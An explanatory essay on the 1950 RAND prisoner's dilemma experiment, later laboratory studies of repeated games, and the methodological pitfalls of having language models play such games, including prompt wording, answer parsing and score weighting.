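# Early game theory experiments and the evaluation of AI in strategic games

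## Games, equilibrium and what an experiment can test

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations, such as chess or a price war between two shops, in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. From about 1950, researchers at the RAND Corporation in California, and soon afterwards in universities, had people play such games and compared their choices with the theory's solutions. The two often differed, and the experimenters disagreed about why. Researchers now have language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play many of the same games, partly to learn how these systems will behave when they deal with one another. The disagreement about why choices differ from the theory also applies to these results.

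In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, the information each has when choosing, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that the player is assumed to want to maximise. When chance is involved, the player maximises the average payoff, weighted by probability. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. If all players choose once and simultaneously, a strategy is an action or a set of probabilities for choosing among the actions.

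### The prisoner's dilemma

The game experimenters have used most has two players, here called Row and Column, who simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets more by defecting in either case, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Column. If both players maximize their own payoffs, they each get 1, although they would each have gotten 3 by cooperating.

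A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium among the four cells, since a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Where one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too.

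The dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a player must get the most from defecting on a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, still less from mutual defection, and the least from being the lone cooperator. The name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker made up to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford, in which two prisoners decide whether to confess.

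A player can apply dominance knowing only their own payoffs. Other predictions also depend on how the player expects others to reason. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation between language models, includes the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Naming 4 is never worse than naming 5 and sometimes better, so a careful player discards 5. Once both have discarded 5, the same reasoning favours 3 over 4, and then 2 over 3. Both sellers end up naming 2, although they would each have earned 5 if both had named 5. But a seller who doubts that the other will take the argument this far has no reason to go down to 2.

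### Repeated play and backward induction

When the same players meet many times, game theorists treat the whole series as one large game. A strategy for this game must specify a move after every possible sequence of earlier moves. Even two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma give each player 32 strategies, because a player chooses one of two opening moves and one of two replies to each of the four possible first-round results.

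In the repeated game, always defecting is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose Column cooperates until Row defects and then defects for good, a plan known as grim trigger. Over ten rounds, Row earns 14 by always defecting (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine) and 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. But if both players know there will be ten rounds, they still defect in every round in equilibrium. This follows by backward induction, in three steps.

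1. The last round has no future, so it is the single game again, and both players defect.
2. In the round before, both players know that the last round will bring mutual defection whatever they do now. Cooperation today cannot buy cooperation tomorrow, so both defect here too.
3. The same reasoning then applies to the round before that one, and so on back to the first.

The economist Alvin Roth makes this argument about the hundred-round game that two RAND researchers ran in 1950 (*On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, 1993).

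The prediction that both players defect in every round depends on a known last round. Suppose instead that each round is followed by another with probability *d*. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *d*) on average, while defecting now is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *d* is one half or more. As Tewolde and colleagues point out, permanent defection by both players also remains an equilibrium, so the theory no longer predicts a single result. What the instructions say about when play will end can therefore change what counts as a departure from the theory.

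### RAND around 1950

RAND began in December 1945 as a project under contract to the Douglas Aircraft Company, meant to keep scientists available for military planning after the war, and became an independent nonprofit corporation in 1948. Fisher and Walker, in *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation*, describe game theory as prominent in its early research. They name Lloyd Shapley, J. C. C. McKinsey, Melvin Dresher and Martin Shubik among the contributors, with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern as consultants. Game theory probably appealed to Air Force planners because they had to plan against an enemy who was also planning. McKinsey's RAND textbook, *Introduction to the Theory of Games* (1952), covers military strategy alongside poker and bridge.

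Von Neumann and Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. According to Roth, the book made laboratory tests possible by giving experimenters a stronger theory of individual choice and a concern for precisely specified rules. In his doctoral work of 1950, John Nash defined an equilibrium for games in which players cannot make binding agreements and one player's gain need not be another's loss. Dresher and his colleague Merrill Flood wanted to know whether people would learn to reach this equilibrium. In his published account, *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood wrote that the purpose was to explore how far the theory applied to people's actual behaviour in games and bargaining.

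### What a failed prediction rejects

Suppose two people play the game in the table once, for dollars, and both cooperate. The prediction has failed, but it depended on assumptions as well as the theory. The experimenter assumed that the players cared only about the dollars in the table, that they understood the rules, and that the game they faced was the one in the table, with no second round and no consequences if they met afterwards. Their cooperation shows that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which.

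In *Testing game theory*, the economist Jörgen Weibull (2000) argues that reports of people violating equilibrium are usually premature, because experimenters have mostly assumed the players' preferences without checking them. He distinguishes a game from a "game protocol", which consists of the moves and the money or other material results that follow from them. The experimenter controls the protocol, but the game also includes the players' preferences.

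The difference can reverse the conclusion drawn from an experiment. Suppose each player in the table values a dollar for the other at 70 cents of their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 5.1 to each player, compared with 5 for defecting on a cooperator. Cooperating with a defector is worth 3.5, compared with 1.7 for mutual defection. Cooperation is now the dominant action, so two people with these preferences who cooperate are doing what the theory predicts.

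Weibull's own example is a small version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other may refuse it. The proposer either splits the sum equally, which ends the game, or offers the responder 10 per cent. The responder can accept the 10 per cent or reject it, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Early experimenters expected the low offer and its acceptance. Weibull counts five assumptions behind that forecast:

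- the responder prefers the small share to nothing;
- the responder acts on that preference;
- the proposer knows both of these things;
- the proposer prefers 90 per cent to 50;
- the proposer acts on their own preferences and knowledge.

In many experiments, responders reject small shares and proposers offer larger ones. Weibull argues that this happens because the first assumption is false for many people. If a responder would rather have nothing than accept a tenth, and the proposer knows it, backward induction itself leads the proposer to offer an equal split. Even the assumptions that look harmless here fail in other games. In chess, for example, nobody can play perfectly, even if they prefer to win.

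He also cites an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which responders' willingness to reject an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. This is a harder problem for the experimenter because responders care about how an outcome was reached as well as the money. An analyst who solves the final decision separately, as is normally done in backward induction, may therefore be solving a different game.

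One worry is that a defender of the theory can now excuse any result. Vernon Smith (2002) takes this worry seriously in *Method in Experiment*. Philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine problem. A test of a theory always also tests whatever the experimenter had to assume to run it. Smith's example is the complaint that the stakes were too small. If the experimenter multiplies them and behaviour stays the same, the critic can ask for still larger stakes, and the theory becomes impossible to refute. If behaviour moves to equilibrium at some level of payment, the experimenter found that level in the laboratory and could not have derived it from the theory. Experimenters can still test the suspect assumption in the next experiment and learn over time which details matter, so Smith does not conclude that testing is hopeless.

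Weibull suggests that, before applying any solution, experimenters ask players to rank the possible courses of play, but concedes that players who expect to play afterwards may misreport their rankings. Inattention is easier to isolate, and *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2021) describes a way to do it. Participants faced four two-player games, each with a dominant action. Two were prisoner's dilemmas, in which either carelessness or generosity could explain choosing the other action. In the other two games, the dominant action was better for both the individual and the pair, so neither self-interest nor a wish to raise the joint total could explain choosing the alternative. The share of participants who chose it anyway is used to estimate how many were not paying attention.

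### How a language model becomes a player

A language model takes in text and computes probabilities for what text comes next. To have it play a game, an experimenter has to write a program around it, and the choices in that program largely determine which game it plays.

The prompt, the text that the model receives, gives the rules of the game. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, it describes a decision-making game with another player, sets the goal of maximising one's own total points, names the actions A0 and A1, and lists the payoffs for each of the four outcomes. It leaves out the words "prisoner", "cooperate" and "defect" because the game appears many times in models' training text. The game is still easy to recognise, and in a published sample answer Google's Gemini 3 Flash identifies it as a classic prisoner's dilemma before working out that A1 dominates.

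In a repeated game, the program must also include the earlier rounds in each new prompt, because the model has no other record of them in these set-ups. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) added a line for each earlier round, giving both choices and the payoff. Tewolde and colleagues showed the last three rounds. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) showed the last ten in one of its games, to roughly match human working memory and to save time and money. It also relabelled the options in that game, because earlier work had found that models favoured the number 1 over 2 or 3 regardless of what the numbers stood for.

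A model draws its answer at random from its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different moves on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely text, and Tewolde and colleagues set it to 1. They also had each model give a probability for each action and used a program to pick the move, because models are poor at randomising. Most of their six models, released in 2024 and 2025, almost always defected in single games, but the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of them. In some cases, GPT-4o identified one action as dominant but still split its probability between actions to "stay unpredictable".

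A second program, the parser, turns the answer into a move. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) proposes a parser that marks an answer invalid unless it identifies exactly one action. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* discarded invalid answers and repeated the prompt until the model gave a usable letter. That leaves no gaps in the data, but it omits how often the model failed to play. If a model gives more invalid answers when it is leaning towards cooperation, discarding them also makes the model look less cooperative than it is.

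The way scores are averaged across rounds can change which game is being scored. The prompt in CoopEval gives an 80 per cent chance of another round, but the program always runs fifteen rounds, to avoid the noise of random endings, and weights each by the chance that play would have reached it. The fifteenth round therefore counts about 4 per cent as much as the first. A model that exploits a cooperator in the first round, for 3 points, and then earns 1 point a round from mutual defection has a weighted average of 1.41. Its plain average would be 1.13. Tewolde and colleagues warn against the plain average, which some recent studies have used, because it scores a different game from the one described to the model.

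Experiments on AI models rest on assumptions similar to those behind human experiments. An instruction to maximise points takes the place of payment, and whether the model follows it has to be tested. The model also may not fully understand the game. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), researchers quizzed four models on the game in their prompts. All four gave the lowest and highest payoffs correctly every time, but their accuracy in counting a player's past actions ranged from 68 to 97 per cent, a serious weakness in a player whose strategy depends on that record. The prompt may also contain more than the game. The one printed in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs as the table above, but it also states the Nash equilibrium. The researchers acknowledge this as a confound, since a model that defects may have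 read the answer in the prompt instead of working it out.

When people or models depart from equilibrium, the theory may be wrong about how players choose, or repetition may have turned the intended game into a different one. The theory may also have allowed several outcomes, or the wording and layout may have influenced the choice. The players may have misunderstood the rules, still been learning them, wanted something other than the stated payoffs, or recognised the test and changed their behaviour because of it. In 1950, Flood and Dresher concluded from their results that the theory was at fault.

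## The 1950 RAND experiment and the case against equilibrium

In January 1950, Dresher and Flood had two men play a hundred rounds of what is now called the prisoner's dilemma. According to Roth, the game had no name until Tucker came across it on Dresher's blackboard. Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who also worked at RAND, chose the rows. John Williams, a RAND mathematician, chose the columns. They played only each other and communicated nothing but their moves. Payoffs were in pennies, and each man received his total for the hundred rounds. In the table, Alchian's payoff comes first.

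| | Williams defects (column 1) | Williams cooperates (column 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates (row 1)** | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| **Alchian defects (row 2)** | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs. Whatever the other man does, defecting earns Alchian at least half a cent more than cooperating, and Williams at least a cent more. By backward induction, both men should defect in all hundred rounds, which would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. Cooperating throughout would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents.

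Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a course-project account of the match, reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. We can use these counts and the earnings to work out how often each outcome occurred. Let *x* be the number of rounds in which both cooperated. Alchian then cooperated alone in 68 − *x* rounds and lost a cent each time. Williams cooperated alone in 78 − *x* rounds, and Alchian gained a cent each time. Alchian's total in cents is *x*/2 − (68 − *x*) + (78 − *x*), or *x*/2 + 10. He earned 40 cents, so both players cooperated in 60 rounds.

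| Result of the round | Rounds | Alchian's cents | Williams's cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Only Alchian cooperates | 8 | −8 | 16 |
| Only Williams cooperates | 18 | 18 | −18 |
| Both defect | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40** | **65** |

The calculation uses only Alchian's earnings, so arriving at Williams's 65 cents confirms that the published figures agree with one another.

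### What the players wrote

Both men logged a comment on each move. Alchian began by expecting both of them to defect. Williams saw early on that they could do better and started to cooperate, and after about ten rounds Alchian was cooperating too. Econlib (2013) reprinted a similar story from the economist Barkley Rosser, in which Williams asks someone what is wrong with the other player. The story is hearsay, but it matches the logs on who cooperated first.

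Cooperation then kept breaking down. Alchian defected at intervals, and Williams responded by defecting on the next move. Williams wrote "The stinker" after one of Alchian's defections, and elsewhere called him an opportunist and a knave. *fairness vs goodness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes more of the logs, in which Williams wrote, "He's crazy. I'll teach him the hard way," and Alchian complained, "He won't share."

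These exchanges cost both players money. Suppose Alchian defects while Williams cooperates, and in the next round Williams defects while Alchian cooperates. Over the two rounds, Alchian earns 1 − 1 = 0 cents and Williams earns −1 + 2 = 1 cent. Two rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned them 1 cent and 2 cents, so each is a cent worse off. Alchian ended with 10 cents less than he would have had if both had cooperated throughout.

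Both men cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, which leaves 44 rounds of mutual cooperation among the first 82, just over half. Both saw that nobody could retaliate after round 100, and Alchian worried about starting to defect before Williams did. Alchian defected in round 99. According to Stanford's account, both men defected in round 100, but according to a reader's comment under *fairness vs goodness*, Williams still cooperated in that round.

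### Unequal shares

Alchian's complaint about sharing had a basis in the payoffs. Every round of mutual cooperation paid Williams twice what it paid Alchian, and the players had no way to transfer money. Alchian could close the gap only by defecting while Williams cooperated. One such defection after every four rounds of mutual cooperation would have equalized their earnings at 3 cents each per five rounds, or 60 cents each over the whole game. Both would have beaten their equilibrium earnings, and Alchian would have done better than under full cooperation. Williams, however, would have earned 60 cents instead of the dollar he could make under full cooperation, and he punished Alchian's attempts to close the gap.

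On this reading, some of Alchian's 32 defections were bids for a larger share and had little to do with equilibrium. The logs support this, but one man's comments cannot show that unequal payoffs generally make people defect. Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud tested the idea in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2007), using pairs who stayed together for 40 rounds. In the first game, each player got 12 for mutual cooperation, 18 for defecting on a cooperator, 6 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The second game paid both players two thirds of these amounts. In the third, one player had the high payoffs and the other the low ones. Multiplying a player's payoffs by two thirds does not change that player's incentive to defect, so the theory predicts the same behaviour in all three games. Players cooperated 59 per cent of the time in the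 high-paying game and 70 per cent in the low-paying one, but only 39 per cent when the payoffs were unequal. The lower-paid players were also more likely than the higher-paid ones to defect after a round of mutual cooperation, as Alchian had done.

Earlier experiments, which Beckenkamp and colleagues review, gave less uniform results. Croson (1999) found less cooperation when payoffs were unequal (62.5 per cent) than when they were equal (77.5 per cent), but no significant difference between the better-paid and the worse-paid player. Talley (1974) found that full information about payoffs raised cooperation when the payoffs were equal and lowered it when they were unequal. This is hard to explain unless players were comparing their earnings, since seeing the other player's payoffs did not change their own.

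Flood's first report, a RAND memorandum of 1952, soon led the psychologists Alvin Scodel and J. Sayer Minas to run games of their own. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) re-examines one in which cooperation was the dominant action. Players got 4 each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 1. At least one player still defected in 72 per cent of plays. Scodel and Minas thought that their subjects were partly trying to maximise the difference between the two payoffs. The essay supports this explanation but acknowledges that early laboratories seldom checked whether subjects had understood the payoffs, so some of the defections could have been mistakes.

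### The case against equilibrium

Dresher and Flood concluded that people do not, in general, tend to choose equilibrium strategies. They had chosen a game in which the equilibrium paid much less than cooperation. In many other games the equilibrium is also an attractive outcome, so players might reach it for reasons unconnected with the theory. A general theory of play should hold in both kinds of game, but Dresher and Flood expected the low payoff to make theirs a demanding test, and Roth says they were right.

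Equilibrium theory predicted defection on all 200 moves, but the players defected on only 54. Both defected in the same round 14 times, whereas two people tossing coins would be expected to do so about 25 times. Alchian earned 40 cents more than he would have under equilibrium play and Williams earned 15 cents more, so a defender of the theory cannot say that the departures were errors that lost them money.

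Confusion does not seem to explain this pair's choices either. Both men worked in technical fields, and both wrote about the last round much as a game theorist would. They took the first step of the backward induction but did not carry it back through the earlier rounds. Since even they cooperated for 16 rounds in a row near the end, with the incentives in front of them, it was reasonable to doubt that less practised players would do what the theory required. Roth adds that experimenters have since found many times that players' earnings are far from equilibrium but also well short of full cooperation.

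Dresher and Flood also proposed a replacement for the theory, which they called the split-the-difference principle. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood introduces it with the sale of a used car. Suppose the seller will take anything over $600 and the buyer will pay up to $800 (the figures are only for illustration). Both gain from a sale at any price in between, and the usual theory does not determine which one they will settle on. The principle selects $700, which gives each of them half of the $200 gain.

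The same rule applies to the RAND game if we treat equilibrium earnings as what the players get when they fail to cooperate. Without cooperation, Alchian gets nothing and Williams gets 50 cents. The most they can earn together is 150 cents, a dollar more. The rule gives each player half of that extra dollar, so Alchian gets 50 cents and Williams gets a dollar. They earn the same amounts from steady mutual cooperation, so the rule's split matches the outcome in 60 of the 100 rounds, including the long run near the end.

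The rule does less well on the final division. Of the 50 cents that each stood to gain over equilibrium, Alchian got 40 and Williams 15. Splitting the gain equally also favors Williams in their dispute, since it leaves him with twice Alchian's earnings, the division he was trying to enforce. Alchian wanted equal totals, which also splits the difference if one counts from zero. A rule of this kind needs a starting point from which to measure the gain, and the players disagreed about where that was.

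The paper reports six experiments and analyses, and Flood judged that the principle worked satisfactorily in the experiments. One analysis worked out a fair division of five parcels of objects among five players who valued them differently, and considered what happens when some of the players form a coalition. Flood also found that bargainers did badly when they had trouble judging what an outcome was worth to them. One experiment suggested to him that people begin near an equilibrium and then look for a better one. Alchian and Williams's opening rounds fit the first part of that description, but they then moved to a pattern of play that is not an equilibrium in a game with a known last round.

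Another early RAND test favours fairness over equilibrium but does not clearly favour Flood's rule of splitting the difference. *These agents aren't rational*, a Times Higher Education review of a book by the historian Mirowski, describes a test in which RAND secretaries could choose either a fixed cash prize or a larger sum to be shared with someone else. They appealed to fairness in dividing the money and almost never reached the solution the theory gave. Suppose the prize was $10 and the sum to be shared was $16. Splitting the difference gives the first secretary $13 and the second $3, because the first could have had $10 without any agreement. An equal division gives each of them $8. If the secretaries meant equal shares by fairness, they ignored the fixed prize the first could have taken alone, which Flood's rule takes into account.

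### One pair of colleagues

The detailed record of the hundred-round game covers one pair. The rounds were not independent observations, since each man was reacting to what the other had just done. A more patient Alchian or a less punitive Williams might have produced quite different counts. Roth mentions that Howard Raiffa ran prisoner's dilemma experiments independently in 1950, but Raiffa did not publish them, so there was no second set of results to compare.

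Alchian and Williams were also unusual subjects because they were colleagues at an institute that studied games. They may have cared about how they looked to each other and to others at RAND, where a reputation for reasonableness could easily be worth more than the dollar or so at stake. The small sums are also a problem in themselves. Scodel and Minas paid their subjects too, and some of their observations made them wonder whether very small payments differed from imaginary ones.

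Flood said at the start of the 1958 paper that the experiment was preliminary. He and Dresher also printed a comment from Nash, who held that the hundred rounds were one large game, but they kept their own interpretation. Some of Flood's later plans do address the difficulties. In *Testing Organization Theories*, Flood (1952) proposed another game of 100 plays, in which neither subject would know who the other was or what the other was paid. They could send only a few fixed messages, to propose a joint choice or to accept, reject or pass on one. The experimenter would urge them to maximise their own receipts and tell them that both could come out ahead. Flood played a crude version himself, found the choices difficult and felt that he and the other subject ought to be able to cooperate.

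Flood wrote there that game theory had not settled what the players "will or should" do without payments between them. The proposed game is closely related to the 1950 one, except that a player can accept the other's proposal and so settle the outcome for both. Flood did not think the theory made a definite prediction for the proposed game that an experiment could refute. According to Stanford's account, which quotes the writer William Poundstone, both men had hoped that somebody would resolve the dilemma with a better theory of such games, but Poundstone concludes that nobody did.

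### Reading a model's cooperation rate

A researcher might have two copies of a language model play a hundred rounds, find that 73 per cent of the moves are cooperative, and conclude that the model does not play rationally. Dresher and Flood made the same inference from the play of Alchian and Williams, who also cooperated in 73 per cent of their moves. The researcher's inference is as strong as theirs only if the prompt states the number of rounds, because without a known last round the theory no longer singles out constant defection. The researcher also needs some other rule that predicts what the model did, since "not rational" does not predict any particular pattern of play.

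The cooperation rate alone doesn't show how often the players cooperated together or how their play changed over time. Alchian cooperated in 68 of the 100 rounds and Williams in 78, so they could have cooperated together in as few as 46 rounds or as many as 68. A model that cooperates steadily until round 98 can have the same average as one that alternates between retaliation and truce. Reporting how often each combination of moves occurred, and in what order, takes almost no effort, and the 1950 result is still worth debating because those details were published.

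Unequal payoffs would also help. In a symmetric game, a model that maximizes the joint total and a model that equalizes earnings both cooperate, so the researcher cannot tell them apart. In Alchian's position, the first would cooperate throughout and earn half as much as its partner, while the second would try to defect in about one round in five.

The RAND experiment had only one pair of players, Alchian and Williams, and tests of language models can have a similar limitation even when they include many more games. A thousand games between copies of one model, all with the same prompt, give a precise estimate of how that model responds to that prompt. But they are more like a thousand replays by Alchian and Williams than games between a thousand new pairs, so a claim about language models in general requires testing other models and prompts.

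A model's written reasoning deserves as much attention as Alchian's and Williams's logs have received. In the single games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, when GPT-4o cooperated to stay unpredictable, it misunderstood the game, because unpredictability has no value when one action is dominant. Such cooperation is poor evidence for a rival principle such as Flood's. Alchian and Williams did know what defecting would pay, which is clear only from their comments.

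## The objection that the players were in a different game

Dresher and Flood treated the experiment as a hundred plays of a small game. Nash objected that Alchian and Williams had really played "one large multimove game". Dresher and Flood printed his comment in *Some Experimental Games*, and Roth reproduces it. Nash thought an experimenter could treat rounds as independent trials in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because the players have no future favours to offer each other. Alchian and Williams could reward and punish each other, and Nash thought it obvious from the results that they had.

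### Why cooperation was nearly an equilibrium

Nash accepted that the only exact equilibrium of the large game still has both men defecting throughout. But he pointed to another pair of strategies, in which each man plays what is now called grim trigger.

If both men had followed this plan for a hundred rounds, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Alchian's best reply to Williams's grim trigger is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, when Williams can no longer respond. That earns him an extra half cent. Williams can gain an extra cent in the same way. Each man could therefore raise his earnings by only 1 per cent, which is why Nash called the strategies "very nearly at equilibrium".

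They become an exact equilibrium if the players do not know when the game will end. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *d*.

- Alchian earns half a cent a round while both cooperate, which is worth ½/(1 − *d*) on average. If he defects, he gets 1 cent now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when ½/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, so *d* must be at least 1/2.
- Williams earns 1/(1 − *d*) by cooperating. If he defects, he gets 2 cents now and half a cent in each later round, which is worth 2 + ½*d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good when *d* is at least 2/3.

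If each round has a 2/3 chance of being followed by another, the game lasts three rounds on average, and mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. It cannot be one if the players know that the game will last exactly a hundred rounds.

Nash also compared backward induction to the Hangman's Paradox, in which a prisoner rules out each possible day of a surprise execution by working back from the last. He thought nobody could carry out such reasoning properly over a hundred trials. He expected players to behave roughly as if the end were uncertain, with some aggression near the end and a few earlier defections to test the opponent.

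Rounds 83 to 99 fit this description well, but the earlier rounds do not. Under grim trigger, Alchian's first defection would have ended cooperation for good, but the two men kept returning to it. Nash also found it striking how much of the gain from cooperation they had missed, and wrote, "One would have thought them more rational."

Dresher and Flood welcomed the comments but would not change their interpretation. They had a reasonable case, because the theory predicts the same result in the large game as in the small one, and that prediction failed. Nash could explain the failure only by adding a claim about how far people can reason. But an incentive of 1 per cent is little reason to expect anyone to abandon cooperation, especially in the first round.

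Nash proposed a redesign that would test his objection. Players would rotate opponents, and nobody would learn what others had chosen until all the trials were over. Rotation would stop a player from rewarding or punishing the same partner later, and withholding the choices would prevent players from reacting to them during the trials. Nash predicted that the results would be "quite different".

### Strangers and uncertain endings

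Duffy and Ochs later ran a prisoner's dilemma in which some people kept one partner and others were re-paired at random after every round. Each round had a 90 per cent chance of leading to another. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* reports that people with a fixed partner cooperated 55 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who were re-paired. This strongly supports Nash's view that the interaction between rounds mattered.

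Even rotation can leave the rounds connected. A player who suffers a defection may defect on somebody else, and the effect may eventually get back to the first defector. Dal Bó ruled this out in an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. He divided the players in each session into two groups, let each pair play only one game together, and ordered the pairings so that nobody's choices could influence their future partners. In one-round games, 26 per cent of players cooperated in their first game. By the tenth game, with a new partner each time, only 5 to 7 per cent did.

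These players saw the result of each game before starting the next, which Nash's redesign would have prevented. If they learned from those results to defect, cooperation under Nash's full design might have stayed closer to 26 per cent. His design isolates the single game but also removes the experience that brings people closer to the game's equilibrium.

Dal Bó mainly compared games with known endings to games with uncertain ones. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die in public after each round to decide whether the game continued. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds, which Dal Bó set to the average length of the corresponding random games. The table shows the percentage of players who cooperated in the longest games, leaving out each player's first three.

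| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exactly four rounds** | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| **3/4 chance of another round** | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |

Both groups expected four rounds at the outset, so the length of the game cannot explain the difference. Players who knew that the fourth round was the last cooperated in that round about as rarely as players in a single-round game. The effect of the ending was already visible in the first round.

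He also tested the theory's threshold directly, using two sets of payoffs and a 1/2 chance of continuing. Mutual cooperation paid 65 points and mutual defection 35 in the first version, and 75 and 45 in the second. The payoffs when only one player defected were the same in both. By the calculation used for Alchian and Williams, cooperation could be an equilibrium only in the second version, because it needs a continuation probability of about 0.54 in the first and 0.45 in the second. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds in the first version and 19 per cent in the second. The theory correctly predicted which version would produce more cooperation, although most pairs in the second still failed to cooperate.

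Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found the same pattern in data from 15 papers and 2,415 people. When cooperation could be an equilibrium, 51 per cent of people cooperated in the first round of their first game and 49 per cent in the first round of their seventh. When it could not, first-round cooperation fell from 34 to 14 per cent between the same two games.

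Many people defect even when cooperation is an equilibrium, partly because they cannot be sure what their partner will do. If Alchian had thought Williams equally likely to follow grim trigger or to always defect, he would have needed a 3/4 chance of another round to make cooperation worthwhile, instead of 1/2. Williams, with the same doubt about Alchian, would have needed 5/6 instead of 2/3. Across the 15 papers, 56 per cent of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game when this stricter condition held, and 16 per cent when it did not.

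Experience also changes how much the chance of another round affects cooperation. Roth and Murnighan found in 1978 that this chance made only a modest difference, but each of their subjects played one repeated game under each condition. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the later data to estimate the effect with the same payoffs and more practice. They estimated that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first game, and from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth.

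The evidence is not entirely consistent. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which people paid into a shared fund. People did not contribute more when the ending was uncertain, although their contributions fell more between the first and last rounds when they knew the number of rounds in advance.

### How cooperation unravels when the end is known

Alchian and Williams knew that they would play exactly a hundred rounds, so their cooperation needs another explanation. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) tested whether people cooperate in longer games because backward induction then takes more steps. Students at New York University played games of either four or eight rounds and always knew the length. Each student played 20 or 30 of these games and was randomly paired again for each one. Mutual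 cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In the "difficult" version, a player who defected on a cooperator got 87 and the cooperator got 5. In the "easy" version, these payoffs were 63 and 22.

The researchers considered players who can only follow grim trigger or always defect, and calculated how confident a player must be that the partner is following grim trigger before doing the same is the better choice. The required confidence is lower in longer games, because cooperating with a cooperator brings gains in more rounds, while meeting a defector still means only one bad round.

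The same calculation works for 1950. If Williams follows grim trigger, Alchian earns 50 cents by following it too and 1 cent by always defecting, a difference of 49 cents. If Williams always defects, grim trigger costs Alchian 1 cent. Cooperation was therefore a good bet for Alchian if he thought there was more than a 2 per cent chance that Williams was following grim trigger. For Williams, the threshold was 3 per cent.

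In the New York experiment, the required confidence was much higher. The table gives it alongside the percentage of players who cooperated.

| Game | Confidence needed | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29 | 20 | 3 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49 | 57 | 4 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49 | 45 | 4 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80 | 88 | 3 |

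The two middle games require the same confidence, but backward induction takes twice as many steps in the eight-round game. If the extra steps made people cooperate, they should have cooperated more in that game, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference in the first round. This counts against Nash's idea that people cooperate because the reasoning is too long, although eight rounds is far short of a hundred. His observation that cooperation cost the players almost nothing fits the results better.

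In the easy eight-round game, people learned to cooperate more at the start and less at the end. Most came to use what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round, as long as the partner does too, and then defects. The best reply to somebody who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6. Consistent with this, among pairs who got past the first round without a defection, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

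So the players did something like backward induction, but very slowly and through experience. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated a thousand games. In the easy eight-round version, early-round cooperation was still declining at the end of the simulation but had not disappeared. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent.

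These two kinds of learning also help explain why earlier studies had conflicting results. In ten-round games run by Andreoni and Miller, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last, which looks like the opposite of unravelling. Embrey and colleagues argue that beginners switch between cooperating and defecting. As they learn to sustain cooperation, their first defection comes later, even if they are also learning to defect near the end.

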